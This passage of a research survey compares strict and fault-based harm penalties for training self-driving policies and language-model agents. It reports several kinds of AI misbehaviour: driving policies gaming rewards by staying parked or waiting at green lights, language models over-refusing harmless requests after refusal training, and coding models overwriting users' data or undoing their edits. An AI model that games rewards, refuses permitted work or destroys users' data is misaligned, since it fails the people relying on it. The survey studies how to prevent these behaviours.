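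Comparing an agent's action with inaction can also be lenient if someone else was about to cause the same harm. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by a plain comparison Alice did no harm. To correct this, they suppose that Alice doesn't steal the clubs and that Eve still behaves as she actually did. Eve took nothing, so Bob would still have his clubs, which means Alice did harm him.

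This correction doesn't suit every case. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Richens and colleagues think the plain comparison fits better here, because Alice acted only to prevent what Eve would have done. On the server, though, a plain comparison would let an agent delete, without penalty, any folder that a faulty script was about to remove. The trainer has to decide whether to count such deletions as harm.

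Under other definitions, an agent is responsible for more harms. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts counterfactual accounts with causal ones, under which a decision harms someone if it is a cause of harm. Richens and colleagues object to one causal definition using the case of an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, but a different sniper would have done so if the officer had tried. The soldier would have died either way, yet by that definition the officer did harm. A training penalty based on this definition could punish an agent for a death it couldn't have prevented.

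Side-effect penalties are mostly strict. They have no term for care, so a careful but unlucky agent receives the same penalty as a careless one that does the same damage. Like strict liability in law, they exclude harm that would have happened without the agent. They resemble a fault-based penalty only when the default behavior they compare the agent against is careful conduct. Attainable utility preservation goes further than a strict penalty for harm because it also penalizes changes that hurt nobody. If an agent trained with it does too little, that is weak evidence that a penalty for harm alone would have the same effect.

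### From gridworlds to larger problems

The original form of relative reachability compares every pair of possible states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. Attainable utility preservation needs only estimates for each extra goal, so it is easier to scale up. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a similar penalty to software tasks and text-based games, and adjusted the penalty's weight during use instead of fixing it in advance.

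Li and colleagues tested their harm penalty on 60 months of records for each of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. Each month, the agent chose one of four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference for measuring harm. The table shows the results estimated under one assumption about how a patient's responses to different drugs are related.

| Policy | Average outcome (higher is better) | Harm rate |
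|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Penalty weight 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Penalty weight 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The lightest of these penalties more than halved the harm rate and reduced the average outcome by 12%. Raising the weight from 3 to 7 nearly halved the harm rate again and reduced the average outcome by only another 4%. The agent became more conservative but kept most of the benefit. However, it had to choose a treatment every month and could not decline.

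These figures depend on how each patient would have responded to a different treatment, which nobody can observe. At a weight of 5, the estimated harm rate ranged from 8.1% to 11.3%, depending on how closely Li and colleagues assumed a patient's responses to different drugs were related. A trainer that could not rerun events without the agent's action would face the same difficulty.

Changing the default over time creates another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, compare three invented options for tuberculosis:

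- Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep a dormant infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly drug-resistant infection.
- Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that accepted each new treatment because it helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore end up using weak antibiotics, which harm most patients compared with no treatment.

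This happens because the comparison counts how many people are worse off but ignores by how much. The formula used by Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss. A trainer can also avoid cycling between options by keeping the default fixed, since each option then has a single score. That is harder if the default is the current standard of care, which changes with practice.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers studying side effects in language-model agents have mostly tested agents rather than trained them to avoid side effects. Its training experiments used examples of what not to do, and none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left this unclear. If that result holds more widely, penalties may need to be combined with examples of the careful behaviour the trainer wants.

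Some recent tests don't require estimating what would have happened otherwise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks whether an agent changed anything that its user had not authorized. Across 201 simulated office tasks and 11 leading models, agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. A program can check this reliably, but the test doesn't measure harm to bystanders. It would count an unauthorized change that hurt nobody, and it would miss the harm if a user authorized deleting a folder that belongs to another firm.

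## Evidence from self-driving research

In most of the gridworlds, an agent could avoid all damage, but another driver can hit a self-driving car no matter how carefully the car drives. Researchers who train self-driving software therefore have to decide whether a car should lose reward for every collision or only for those that are its own fault, and there are working systems of both kinds.

### A formal duty of care

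In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua turned tort law's duty of care into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" rejects the goal of never having an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can have vehicles on every side, and it cannot stop one of them from hitting it. It could eliminate that risk only by staying in the parking lot. An absolute ban on accidents would therefore cause inaction, according to this argument. The argument has less force against a moderate penalty that applies regardless of fault, because a car would still make any trip worth more than the risk.

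RSS instead aims for a car that never causes an accident and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It formalizes five rules:

- Do not hit a car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way if others have not given it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the rear car travels at speed u and the front car at speed v. The front car brakes as hard as B. The rear car takes time t to respond, accelerates at a during that time, and then brakes at only b. To avoid a collision even then, the rear car needs a gap of at least

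d = ut + ½at² + (u + at)²/2b − v²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) lists sample values of t = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car needs about 59 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance is about 34 metres.

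When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. If two cars collide, the one that failed to respond properly is to blame. Under RSS, this can be the front car, for example if it rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind.

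If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a car following at exactly 34 metres could hit it. The follower did everything RSS requires, so a fault-based penalty would not apply, but a strict one would.

A trainer could prevent such crashes by assuming that the car ahead may brake harder. In the extreme case, the following car would treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 59 metres away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the values to assume. That choice also determines how much harm a compliant car may cause without blame.

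RSS has other weaknesses. Hasuo points out that its five principles are informal, so nobody can strictly prove that a car following the formulas also acts responsibly. The braking it requires can be harsh. RSS also will not end accidents, because human drivers may not follow it, but Hasuo responds that it still identifies who is liable and so protects manufacturers from unexpected claims. That protection also gives manufacturers an interest in lenient parameter values.

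In economic terms, RSS regulates a car's level of care but not its level of activity. It gives a car that keeps a safe distance no reason to skip a trip of little value or take a quieter road.

The case for judging conduct is strongest for rare disasters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at about one per million hours of human driving, and wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that by counting deaths would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Those miles could be simulated, but the simulator might not predict how people would react to a car that behaved in a new way. Penalizing all harms has the same problem, because the worst harms on real roads are too rare for a car to learn much from them.

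### Which collisions count

Researchers often test driving software in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, or in NAVSIM, a related benchmark that scores four seconds of driving at a time. Both multiply the rest of the car's score by a "no at-fault collision" term. If the car is at fault for hitting another vehicle, its score drops to zero. In NAVSIM, hitting a traffic cone or other fixed object only halves the score.

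The main reason for considering fault is a limitation of the simulation. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car under test. One may therefore rear-end the test car if it brakes earlier than the original human driver did. Excusing such collisions corrects for this unrealistic behavior.

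Trainers face the same problem. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained one driving policy in nuPlan and another in CARLA, a simulator of invented towns. The table compares their penalties with two scoring rules and the training penalty in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the driving benchmark described earlier.

| Rule | Collisions that do not count |
|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, training in CARLA | None |
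| Jaeger and colleagues, training in nuPlan | Any while the car is moving at less than 0.05 m/s |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, training | None |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, scoring | Any while the car is moving at less than 0.1 m/s, and hits from behind or the side while it keeps its lane |
| Dauner and colleagues, scoring in NAVSIM | Hits from behind by moving traffic, and side hits while the car is in a single lane outside an intersection |

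The scoring rule in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* follows nuPlan's and exempts a stationary car. NAVSIM's list of at-fault collisions doesn't mention the speed of the car under test, so it is unclear whether NAVSIM also exempts a stationary car.

Simulated driving tests can blame a driver who did nothing careless. Jaeger and colleagues replayed human drivers' exact recorded paths in nuPlan. With the original traffic, the humans scored 99.8 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. When simulated vehicles that react to their surroundings replaced that traffic, the same paths scored 85.6. The humans had responded sensibly to the traffic they saw, but the replay could not adjust to the new traffic.

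### What the exemption rewards

The benchmarks never count a stationary car as at fault, but they also measure progress, which discourages parking as a way to earn a good score. A car classed as stuck under nuPlan can lose its whole score, as it would after an at-fault collision. The exemption therefore does little for a car that never moves, but it can help one that has made enough progress and stops just before another vehicle hits it. Stopping may reduce the force of the impact, but the car is also excused if it stops across someone else's path.

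NAVSIM penalizes parking less. Besides its pass-or-fail terms, it gives a weight of 5 to progress, 5 to keeping clear of imminent collisions, and 2 to comfort. A car that safely stays put could get 7 of those 12 points, or 0.58. A perfect drive scores 1, and an at-fault crash with another vehicle scores 0. A policy that maximized this score would therefore drive unless the chance of an at-fault crash within four seconds exceeded 42%. A score can be lenient by excusing some collisions or by penalizing the others too little.

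*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives a score of zero to any car that fails to reach its goal. In 1,000 difficult scenes with simple rule-based traffic, a cautious rule-based planner had at-fault collisions in 1.7% of scenes and reached its goal in 25%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had at-fault collisions in 4.0% and reached its goal in 80%. The learned policy's score was nearly twice as high. A trainer who selected policies by this score would select against inaction, even if that led to more at-fault collisions.

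A strict penalty can also discourage a car from standing still. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier system by Lu and colleagues whose reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road. If other vehicles had reacted to the car, its best policy would have been never to move. It learned to drive partly because it also imitated human drivers, and partly because the other vehicles followed recorded paths and would hit it if it stood still. Exempting stationary cars from the collision penalty would have removed that second reason to move.

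### How heavy the penalty must be

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* tested whether published reward functions penalized collisions heavily enough. It compared the total reward for staying parked with the total for driving normally and then crashing halfway to the destination. Of the nine reward functions for which it could estimate both totals, seven gave a higher total to the drive that ended in a crash.

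The paper also calculated how much risk each function would accept. Let p be the probability of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

reward for parking = p × reward for arriving + (1 − p) × reward for crashing.

At that point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. The distance it covers per crash is therefore

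(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

Suppose parking earns 0, arriving earns 1 and a crash carries a penalty of w. Driving is then better than parking only if p/(1 − p) is greater than w, where p is the probability of arriving without a crash. For a 10-kilometre trip, a penalty of 3 makes driving worthwhile for any car that averages more than 35 kilometres per crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites a US estimate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. To make driving worthwhile only for cars that meet that standard, the penalty would have to be about 80,000 times the reward for arriving.

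None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. A car that crashed 4,666 times as often as those teenagers would have been acceptable under the most cautious function. The comparison is rough, because the paper estimated the drunk teenagers' crash rate by multiplying the rate for their age group by 37. It is also unfair to one of the nine functions, which came from work on a racing video game. But the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

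One objection, raised earlier, is that a heavy penalty can leave a learner stuck in place. The paper argues that a car that would often crash should stay parked, just as a sensible person might in severe weather. The acceptable risk is part of the task and shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. To help the learner get moving, a trainer can raise the penalty gradually or start from a policy that already drives well. Raising the penalty gradually doesn't change which policy is best once the penalty reaches its full weight.

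This answers the objection about which policy is best, but training may still fail to find that policy. With a penalty 80,000 times the reward for a trip, nearly every attempt by a good driver would look harmless, and the penalty for a rare crash would outweigh everything else. A trainer would need a way to limit the effect of luck, such as penalizing estimated risk.

### Driving under a light penalty

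*CaRL* shows that a recent reward can fail the 2021 test and still produce a capable driver. In CARLA, the car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, minus deductions for faults such as speeding. Any collision ends the run and subtracts one point. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway therefore gets 49 points, while one that never moves gets none.

Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the one-point penalty small so that an agent early in training would not lose reward by starting to drive. A crash reduces the agent's reward mainly by preventing further progress along the route. That loss is large early in a route but small near the end, although the victim's injuries would be the same. The agent also gives less weight to later rewards, counting progress ten seconds away at about 37% of its value, so the loss comes mainly from the progress it would have made in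 the next few tens of seconds.

The car still drove despite this strict penalty. On test routes of one to two kilometres, it completed an average of 82% of the distance. It averaged 16.4 km/h, compared with 12.5 km/h for a rule-based planner. Its main failures were missing highway exits and getting hit from behind by cars that ran red lights.

In one of those crashes, the car tried to escape into the opposite lane but accelerated too slowly. A strict penalty gives the car a reason to attempt such an escape even though the other driver is to blame. A rule that excuses every hit from behind removes that reason, but RSS would restore it, because its fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident when it safely can. The effect of a fault-based penalty on such behavior therefore depends on whether its standard of care requires an agent to protect itself from other people's mistakes.

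Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, where each run lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early had no more reward to lose, so the policies they trained drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers therefore added a bonus for every moment the car survived, worth up to 60 of the 100 available points.

A parked car could now collect 60 points with no penalty for collisions, while a car that crashed halfway through its run would get about 50. By the same indifference calculation, driving was still the better choice unless more than about four runs in five ended in such a crash. The trained car did drive, completing 94% of its route in recorded traffic and 91% in traffic that reacted to it.

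The nuPlan result is only weak evidence that exempting stationary cars is harmless. Runs began at the recorded human driver's speed, which in these scenes was often high, so the learner experienced driving from the start. Finishing the route also brought far more reward than parking. With a smaller reward for progress, the same exemption could have had a different effect.

Jaeger and colleagues saw inaction with an older reward function, Roach, which gave points for matching a desired speed, position and direction. When they used larger batches of data for each update, the car stayed still on many routes because it could still score well on position and direction without moving. Its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. With smaller batches, the car sometimes learned to wait at green lights until they turned red.

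They ran into a similar problem when they rewarded comfort, legal speed and distance from other cars separately from progress. A parked car does well on all three. Separating the rewards raised the policy's score in nuPlan but made driving worse in early tests in CARLA. In these experiments, inaction came from rewards a stationary car could earn, not from the collision penalty. Since that penalty was light, the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of a heavy one.

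### Self-play

In self-play, one policy controls many or all of the cars in a scene and learns from all of them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained such policies with a reward modelled on Gigaflow, a system that covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days. Each car in a collision receives a fixed penalty plus a tenth of its speed in metres per second, regardless of fault, so a stationary car hit by another still receives the fixed penalty.

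Unlike the liability rules Shavell studied, this arrangement can penalize both cars for the full harm of a crash, so each has a reason to avoid it no matter which would have been at fault.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* also penalized every collision, and its cars rarely failed to act. In 10,000 traffic scenes they had not trained on, they reached their goals 99.8% of the time and collided 0.44% of the time. At most 0.14% failed through inaction, since the rest arrived, crashed or left the road. But the test conditions made it easy to avoid both inaction and harm. Each goal came from a recorded trip in which a human driver had reached it within nine seconds, and most of the traffic was also trying to avoid collisions. Careful driving left little harm to penalize, so strict and fault-based penalties would have treated a careful car almost identically.

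A policy trained this way can come to rely on other drivers' caution. In the difficult scenes of *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a self-play policy had at-fault collisions in 0.5% of runs when copies of itself controlled the other cars. The rate rose to 4.0% with rule-based traffic and to 21.2% with recorded traffic, which could not swerve or brake to avoid it. Penalizing both cars in a collision had taught the policy to cooperate with copies of itself, but not to be careful around other drivers.

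The same benchmark includes a small test of penalty weight. A policy trained on many different weights received the current weights as an input and was then tested with one weight changed at a time. Cutting the fixed collision penalty from 3 to 0.3 raised at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9% of runs, while average speed rose by only about 2%, from 8.95 to 9.16 m/s.

Some conduct penalties slowed the car more. Removing the penalty for coming too close to hitting the car ahead raised the average speed by 0.74 m/s, and removing the penalty for uncomfortable driving raised it by 0.84 m/s. The benchmark's "normal" and "cautious" drivers had the same collision penalty, but the cautious one had a lower speed limit, a larger required gap, and heavier penalties for discomfort and poor lane-keeping. In one scene, the cautious driver waited at the entrance to an intersection for the whole run, while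 the human driver in the recording went straight in.

A trainer who sees an overcautious car should therefore check the conduct penalties before blaming the penalty for harm. But the experiment tested only one policy, on weights similar to those it had trained with, and even the largest was tiny compared with the 80,000 in the earlier example.

A policy can also learn caution by imitating another policy that was penalized for collisions. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher policy by self-play, using a reward adapted from Gigaflow's that included a collision penalty. A second policy, which saw only images, then learned to copy the teacher's planned paths. After being adapted to real camera images, it was competitive on a later version of NAVSIM, although it had never learned from human driving paths. The second policy had no collision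 penalty of its own, so examining its reward alone would not reveal where its caution came from.

### Comparing the two rules

Both rules are used in self-driving, but no published experiment appears to have compared them on the same policy. Comparisons between existing systems are unreliable.

On nuPlan's test with reactive traffic, Gigaflow scored 93.8 and a version of CaRL tuned for the benchmark scored 93.1. The similar scores are only weak evidence that exempting stationary cars makes little difference, because the systems also differed in other ways. Gigaflow trained on about a thousand times as much data, on different maps and in self-play, and its developers could adjust its reward weights after training. Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of the collision rule.

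The two versions of CaRL are also hard to compare, although they come from the same research group and use much the same method. The car completed 82% of its routes under the strict penalty in CARLA and more than 90% with the exemption in nuPlan. Critics of strict penalties would predict this reduced scope, but other differences could also explain it. CARLA's routes were much longer and included staged hazards, and many of the failures there were missed exits, which have nothing to do with caution. The nuPlan version also had the survival bonus, started at human speed and faced no penalty for running red lights.

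If a car trained under a fault-based penalty learned to let other vehicles hit it, a benchmark that counts only at-fault collisions would not show the resulting increase in collisions.

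## Training experiments with language-model agents

No published experiment appears to have compared penalizing all harms with penalizing only negligent harms by training the same language-model agent each way. The closest experiments penalize agents for forbidden acts or train models to refuse dangerous requests, without measuring whether a bystander was harmed. They can't show which of the two penalties makes an agent more cautious, but they do show when a penalty makes a model do less and what a trainer can do about it.

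### Penalizing forbidden commands

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, separates the reward for finishing a task from the conduct penalty described earlier. A fixed program called a rule engine applies the penalty. It also adds a set amount when the agent does something a rule requires, such as running a check before acting.

The penalty makes the offending action less likely without affecting the agent's other actions in that attempt. If an agent checks three folders properly and then wipes a fourth, it becomes less likely to wipe folders in that situation, but the penalty doesn't change how likely it is to check them. Li and Shi also compare each kind of score with its own group average before combining them, so that differences in task success don't outweigh the rarer penalties.

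The experiments tested the method on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing real commands into an isolated computer. The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is small by current standards. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Result | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and conduct penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
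| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The agent broke fewer rules while doing more, so its improved safety didn't come from inaction. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, and the difference in their success rates is within the variation between runs. Because both succeeded so rarely, the test can't show whether a capable agent would give up useful work to avoid the penalty. The credit for required actions may also explain some of the extra activity.

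Simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service give better evidence of whether the training makes agents complete less work, because the agents usually succeeded at them. Agents trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every attempt, for example by repeating a request that someone had just refused. With the full method, violations almost disappeared, success rates stayed high, and the agents took about as many actions as before. These results held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

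This conduct penalty applies only when an agent breaks a rule, so it is neither strict nor fault-based. It doesn't apply when an agent destroys another firm's files with a command that no rule covers.

An agent can learn much the same lesson from a conduct penalty for skipping a check as from a fault-based penalty. In the earlier disk example, one unchecked clean-up in 500 destroyed files worth $5,000. Subtracting $10 for every skipped check would lower a careless agent's average reward by the same amount as subtracting $5,000 for each loss. But a group of eight unchecked clean-ups has only a 1.6% chance of containing a loss, so the agent would rarely learn anything from the fault-based penalty. It would learn from the conduct penalty whenever some attempts in a group include the check and others don't.

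An agent that follows every rule receives no conduct penalty, even if some of its careful work does harm. The experiments therefore do not show whether penalizing that harm, as a strict penalty does, would make the agent less active.

### Keeping a penalized agent active

Li and Shi give four rules for designing a penalty that doesn't cause inaction:

- Penalize specific acts that a program can detect, and never a lack of progress.
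- Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative.
- Make sure the agent sometimes tries that alternative during training, and can't earn the credit with a trick.

The first rule follows from the fact that an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.

The evidence for the second comes from theorem proving. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The three penalty-only runs mentioned earlier penalized steps that Lean rejected, and success collapsed. Adding a credit for good steps led to perfect success in one run, but the other two still collapsed. Three kinds of reward without any penalty worked in every run.

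Giving an agent credit for certain actions can keep it active even if it never completes a task. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to fix bugs in real software, which was far too hard for it. With only an outcome reward, it learned nothing and took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. They then penalized acts such as repeating a failed command, and gave credit for running tests and making edits. Productive actions rose to 6.5 per attempt in one run and 11.4 in another, but the agent still fixed essentially nothing. Since much of this activity earned credit directly, the experiment shows that a trainer can increase activity by rewarding it, but the added activity isn't necessarily useful.

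The fourth rule matters for teaching precautions. In one test, an agent had to read a second file about access rights and request permission before it could change a protected file. If it skipped those steps, the change seemed to succeed but did nothing. The agent never read the second file, even when its instructions included the rule, so rewards alone could not teach it to. After a single demonstration, it learned to succeed every time on new tasks. Similarly, if an agent never tries an ownership check, a penalty for lost files can only teach it to delete less, whether the penalty is strict or fault-based.

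Rules that don't suit the task can also cause inaction. Li and Shi trained a model to handle customer service for a simulated airline, first using generic rules such as confirming before a risky step. The model complied by no longer taking risky steps, and its performance collapsed within a few rounds of training. Li and Shi avoided the collapse by using rules based on the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, and phasing them out early. But the resulting model did no better on average than one trained on outcomes alone. A fault-based penalty could cause the same collapse if its standard of care required precautions that had little to do with the job.

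Such a penalty also requires judging how careful the agent was, and a trainer might use a language model for this. In a similar experiment, Li and Shi had a small model judge its own rule violations in customer-service tasks. It caught every violation, and only about 6% of its flags were wrong. But when they used its judgments to set penalties, violations averaged 0.94 per attempt, compared with 0.38 when a rule engine set them. Task success was zero with the model as judge and averaged 33% with the rule engine, apparently because one of the engine's three runs succeeded and the other two failed.

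Li and Shi blame the false accusations. In the server example, judging careful work careless 10% of the time had little effect on a perfect learner at moderate penalty weights. Li and Shi's experiment is small, but it suggests that real training may tolerate far fewer errors.

### How refusal training causes over-refusal

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, usually by showing them many requests together with the answers they should give, which are refusals when the requests are harmful. After this training, the models often start refusing harmless requests too.

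Training a model to refuse works much like a conduct penalty for answering. The model should refuse whether or not an answer would have harmed anyone, and even if it could have answered carefully and left out the dangerous part. The training ignores fault in that the model gains nothing by answering carefully.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse this request may also learn to refuse harmless requests containing "Can you help me" or "create a video".

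In one test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests so that only harmless content remained. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally and securely. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before refusal training and all of them afterwards. When the training data also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71.4% of them.

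Xue and colleagues then replaced those 22,000 or so ordinary requests with 248 harmless examples based on the rewritten requests. The table compares the results.

| Test | Before refusal training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but dangerous-looking requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
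| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics and database questions, but the model still refused most dangerous-looking ones and became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. These results come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they miss answers that are unhelpful in other ways.

Another of the paper's experiments is more relevant to agents, which learn largely from rewards. Xue and colleagues trained the same model with a reward based on whether its answers were harmful, instead of giving it refusals to imitate. With the ordinary examples, the model refused no mathematics problems but still refused 98.5% of the dangerous-looking requests. Training with a reward may keep a model from refusing unrelated work without helping it distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

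Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured how refusals spread from one request to another. When a model learns to refuse request x, its probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x).

K is high when the same parameter changes affect the model's answers to both requests. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that only sounded dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process". It stayed high throughout ordinary refusal training, so training the model to refuse harmful requests continued to make it more likely to refuse the harmless ones too.

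They added a stage before refusal training that used 500 harmful requests and 250 that only sounded harmful to push the model's internal representations of the two kinds apart. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then answered 71% of the harmless requests in the OR-Bench test, up from 34%, while its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding the same 250 harmless requests to the refusal training raised the share answered on OR-Bench to only 53%. However, a judge preferred the answers of the model trained with the extra stage to the original version's only 45.8% of the time.

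Correct examples of harmless requests may not be enough to prevent over-refusal, because the harmful examples reinforce one another. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that training on harmful examples adjusts a model's parameters in a few shared directions. When a harmless request looks dangerous, those adjustments favor a refusal over a helpful answer. Harmful requests and these harmless ones were easy to tell apart in the model's middle layers but increasingly overlapped in later ones. The researchers' remedy keeps the parameter updates from harmless requests out of those shared directions and trains the later layers to separate the two kinds of request.

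An agent penalized for harm could develop the same problem. If most of its harmful runs involve deleting files and few of its harmless runs do, it could learn to avoid deletion rather than carelessness. This could happen under either penalty rule, though a fault-based penalty gives the agent more unpenalized examples of careful deletion. The results with matched examples suggest that a trainer should include many jobs that look dangerous but are safe, such as deleting a large folder that really is abandoned.

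### Grading the answer instead of the request

Refusal training gives a model only two options, answering or refusing. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that instead grades each answer by the harm it could do, so the model can answer the safe part of a risky request and leave out the rest. OpenAI reported substantially higher overall helpfulness.

Because the grade depends on possible harm, not on how carefully the model worked, the method resembles a strict penalty on estimated harm. It can still reduce refusals, because the model can lower the penalty by leaving out a dangerous detail and still keep some of the reward. The model then does a smaller version of the task instead of refusing, as the agent in the server example did under a moderately heavy strict penalty.

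OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure in tests with difficult requests. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI changed several parts of training between the two models, including the early training data and the grading during reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading answers.

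Another approach changes how a model reasons before it answers. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that safety reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has already made. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful requests and found that the models rarely reasoned about how to carry out the harmful act. When they did, their final answers tended to be more harmful.

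Kim and Kumar therefore trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to explore harmful possibilities and then give a safe answer. For harmful requests, the rewards were

- min(M(reasoning), 0.3) for the reasoning, and
- 1 − M(answer) for the answer,

where M is a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. The cap of 0.3 stops the model from earning more by making its reasoning ever more harmful. For harmless requests, the reward depended on how helpful the answer was.

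Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole response let the harmful reasoning keep growing and spread to harmless requests, where it made answers less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response solved this. As in RLVP, training worked better when each reward or penalty applied only to the behavior it was meant to change.

The finished model scored 0.930 on a measure that combined resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless but suspicious requests. A version trained only on the safety of its answers scored 0.892. The measure is the root mean square of the two results, so a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. The combined score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from less over-refusal.

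For agents, the experiment suggests a reason not to penalize reasoning about harm. An agent must consider how a deletion might hurt someone before it can decide whether an ownership check is worthwhile. But rewarding harmful reasoning, as Kim and Kumar did, would probably make it harder for a monitor to distinguish an agent weighing a danger from one planning to cause it.

### Training coding agents not to destroy data

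OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training meant to prevent destructive actions. OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt such actions when they encountered changes a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for not undoing them. It also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

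This is a conduct rule in the form of a reward. If the training procedure compares each attempt with its group's average, adding a point for leaving the edits alone has the same effect as subtracting a point for undoing them. The reward doesn't depend on whether the edits were valuable or whether the model checked before undoing them, so it is neither strict nor fault-based. It protects the user rather than bystanders. Like RLVP's penalty, it needs a separate reward for finishing the work.

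OpenAI's later results show why a test of caution should also measure task success. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that earlier models relied partly on extra instructions to be cautious, while the three GPT-5.6 models learned in training to avoid overwriting users' data. The table shows how the models did on tasks where OpenAI had inserted user changes and data that they could overwrite.

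| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided overwriting data and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

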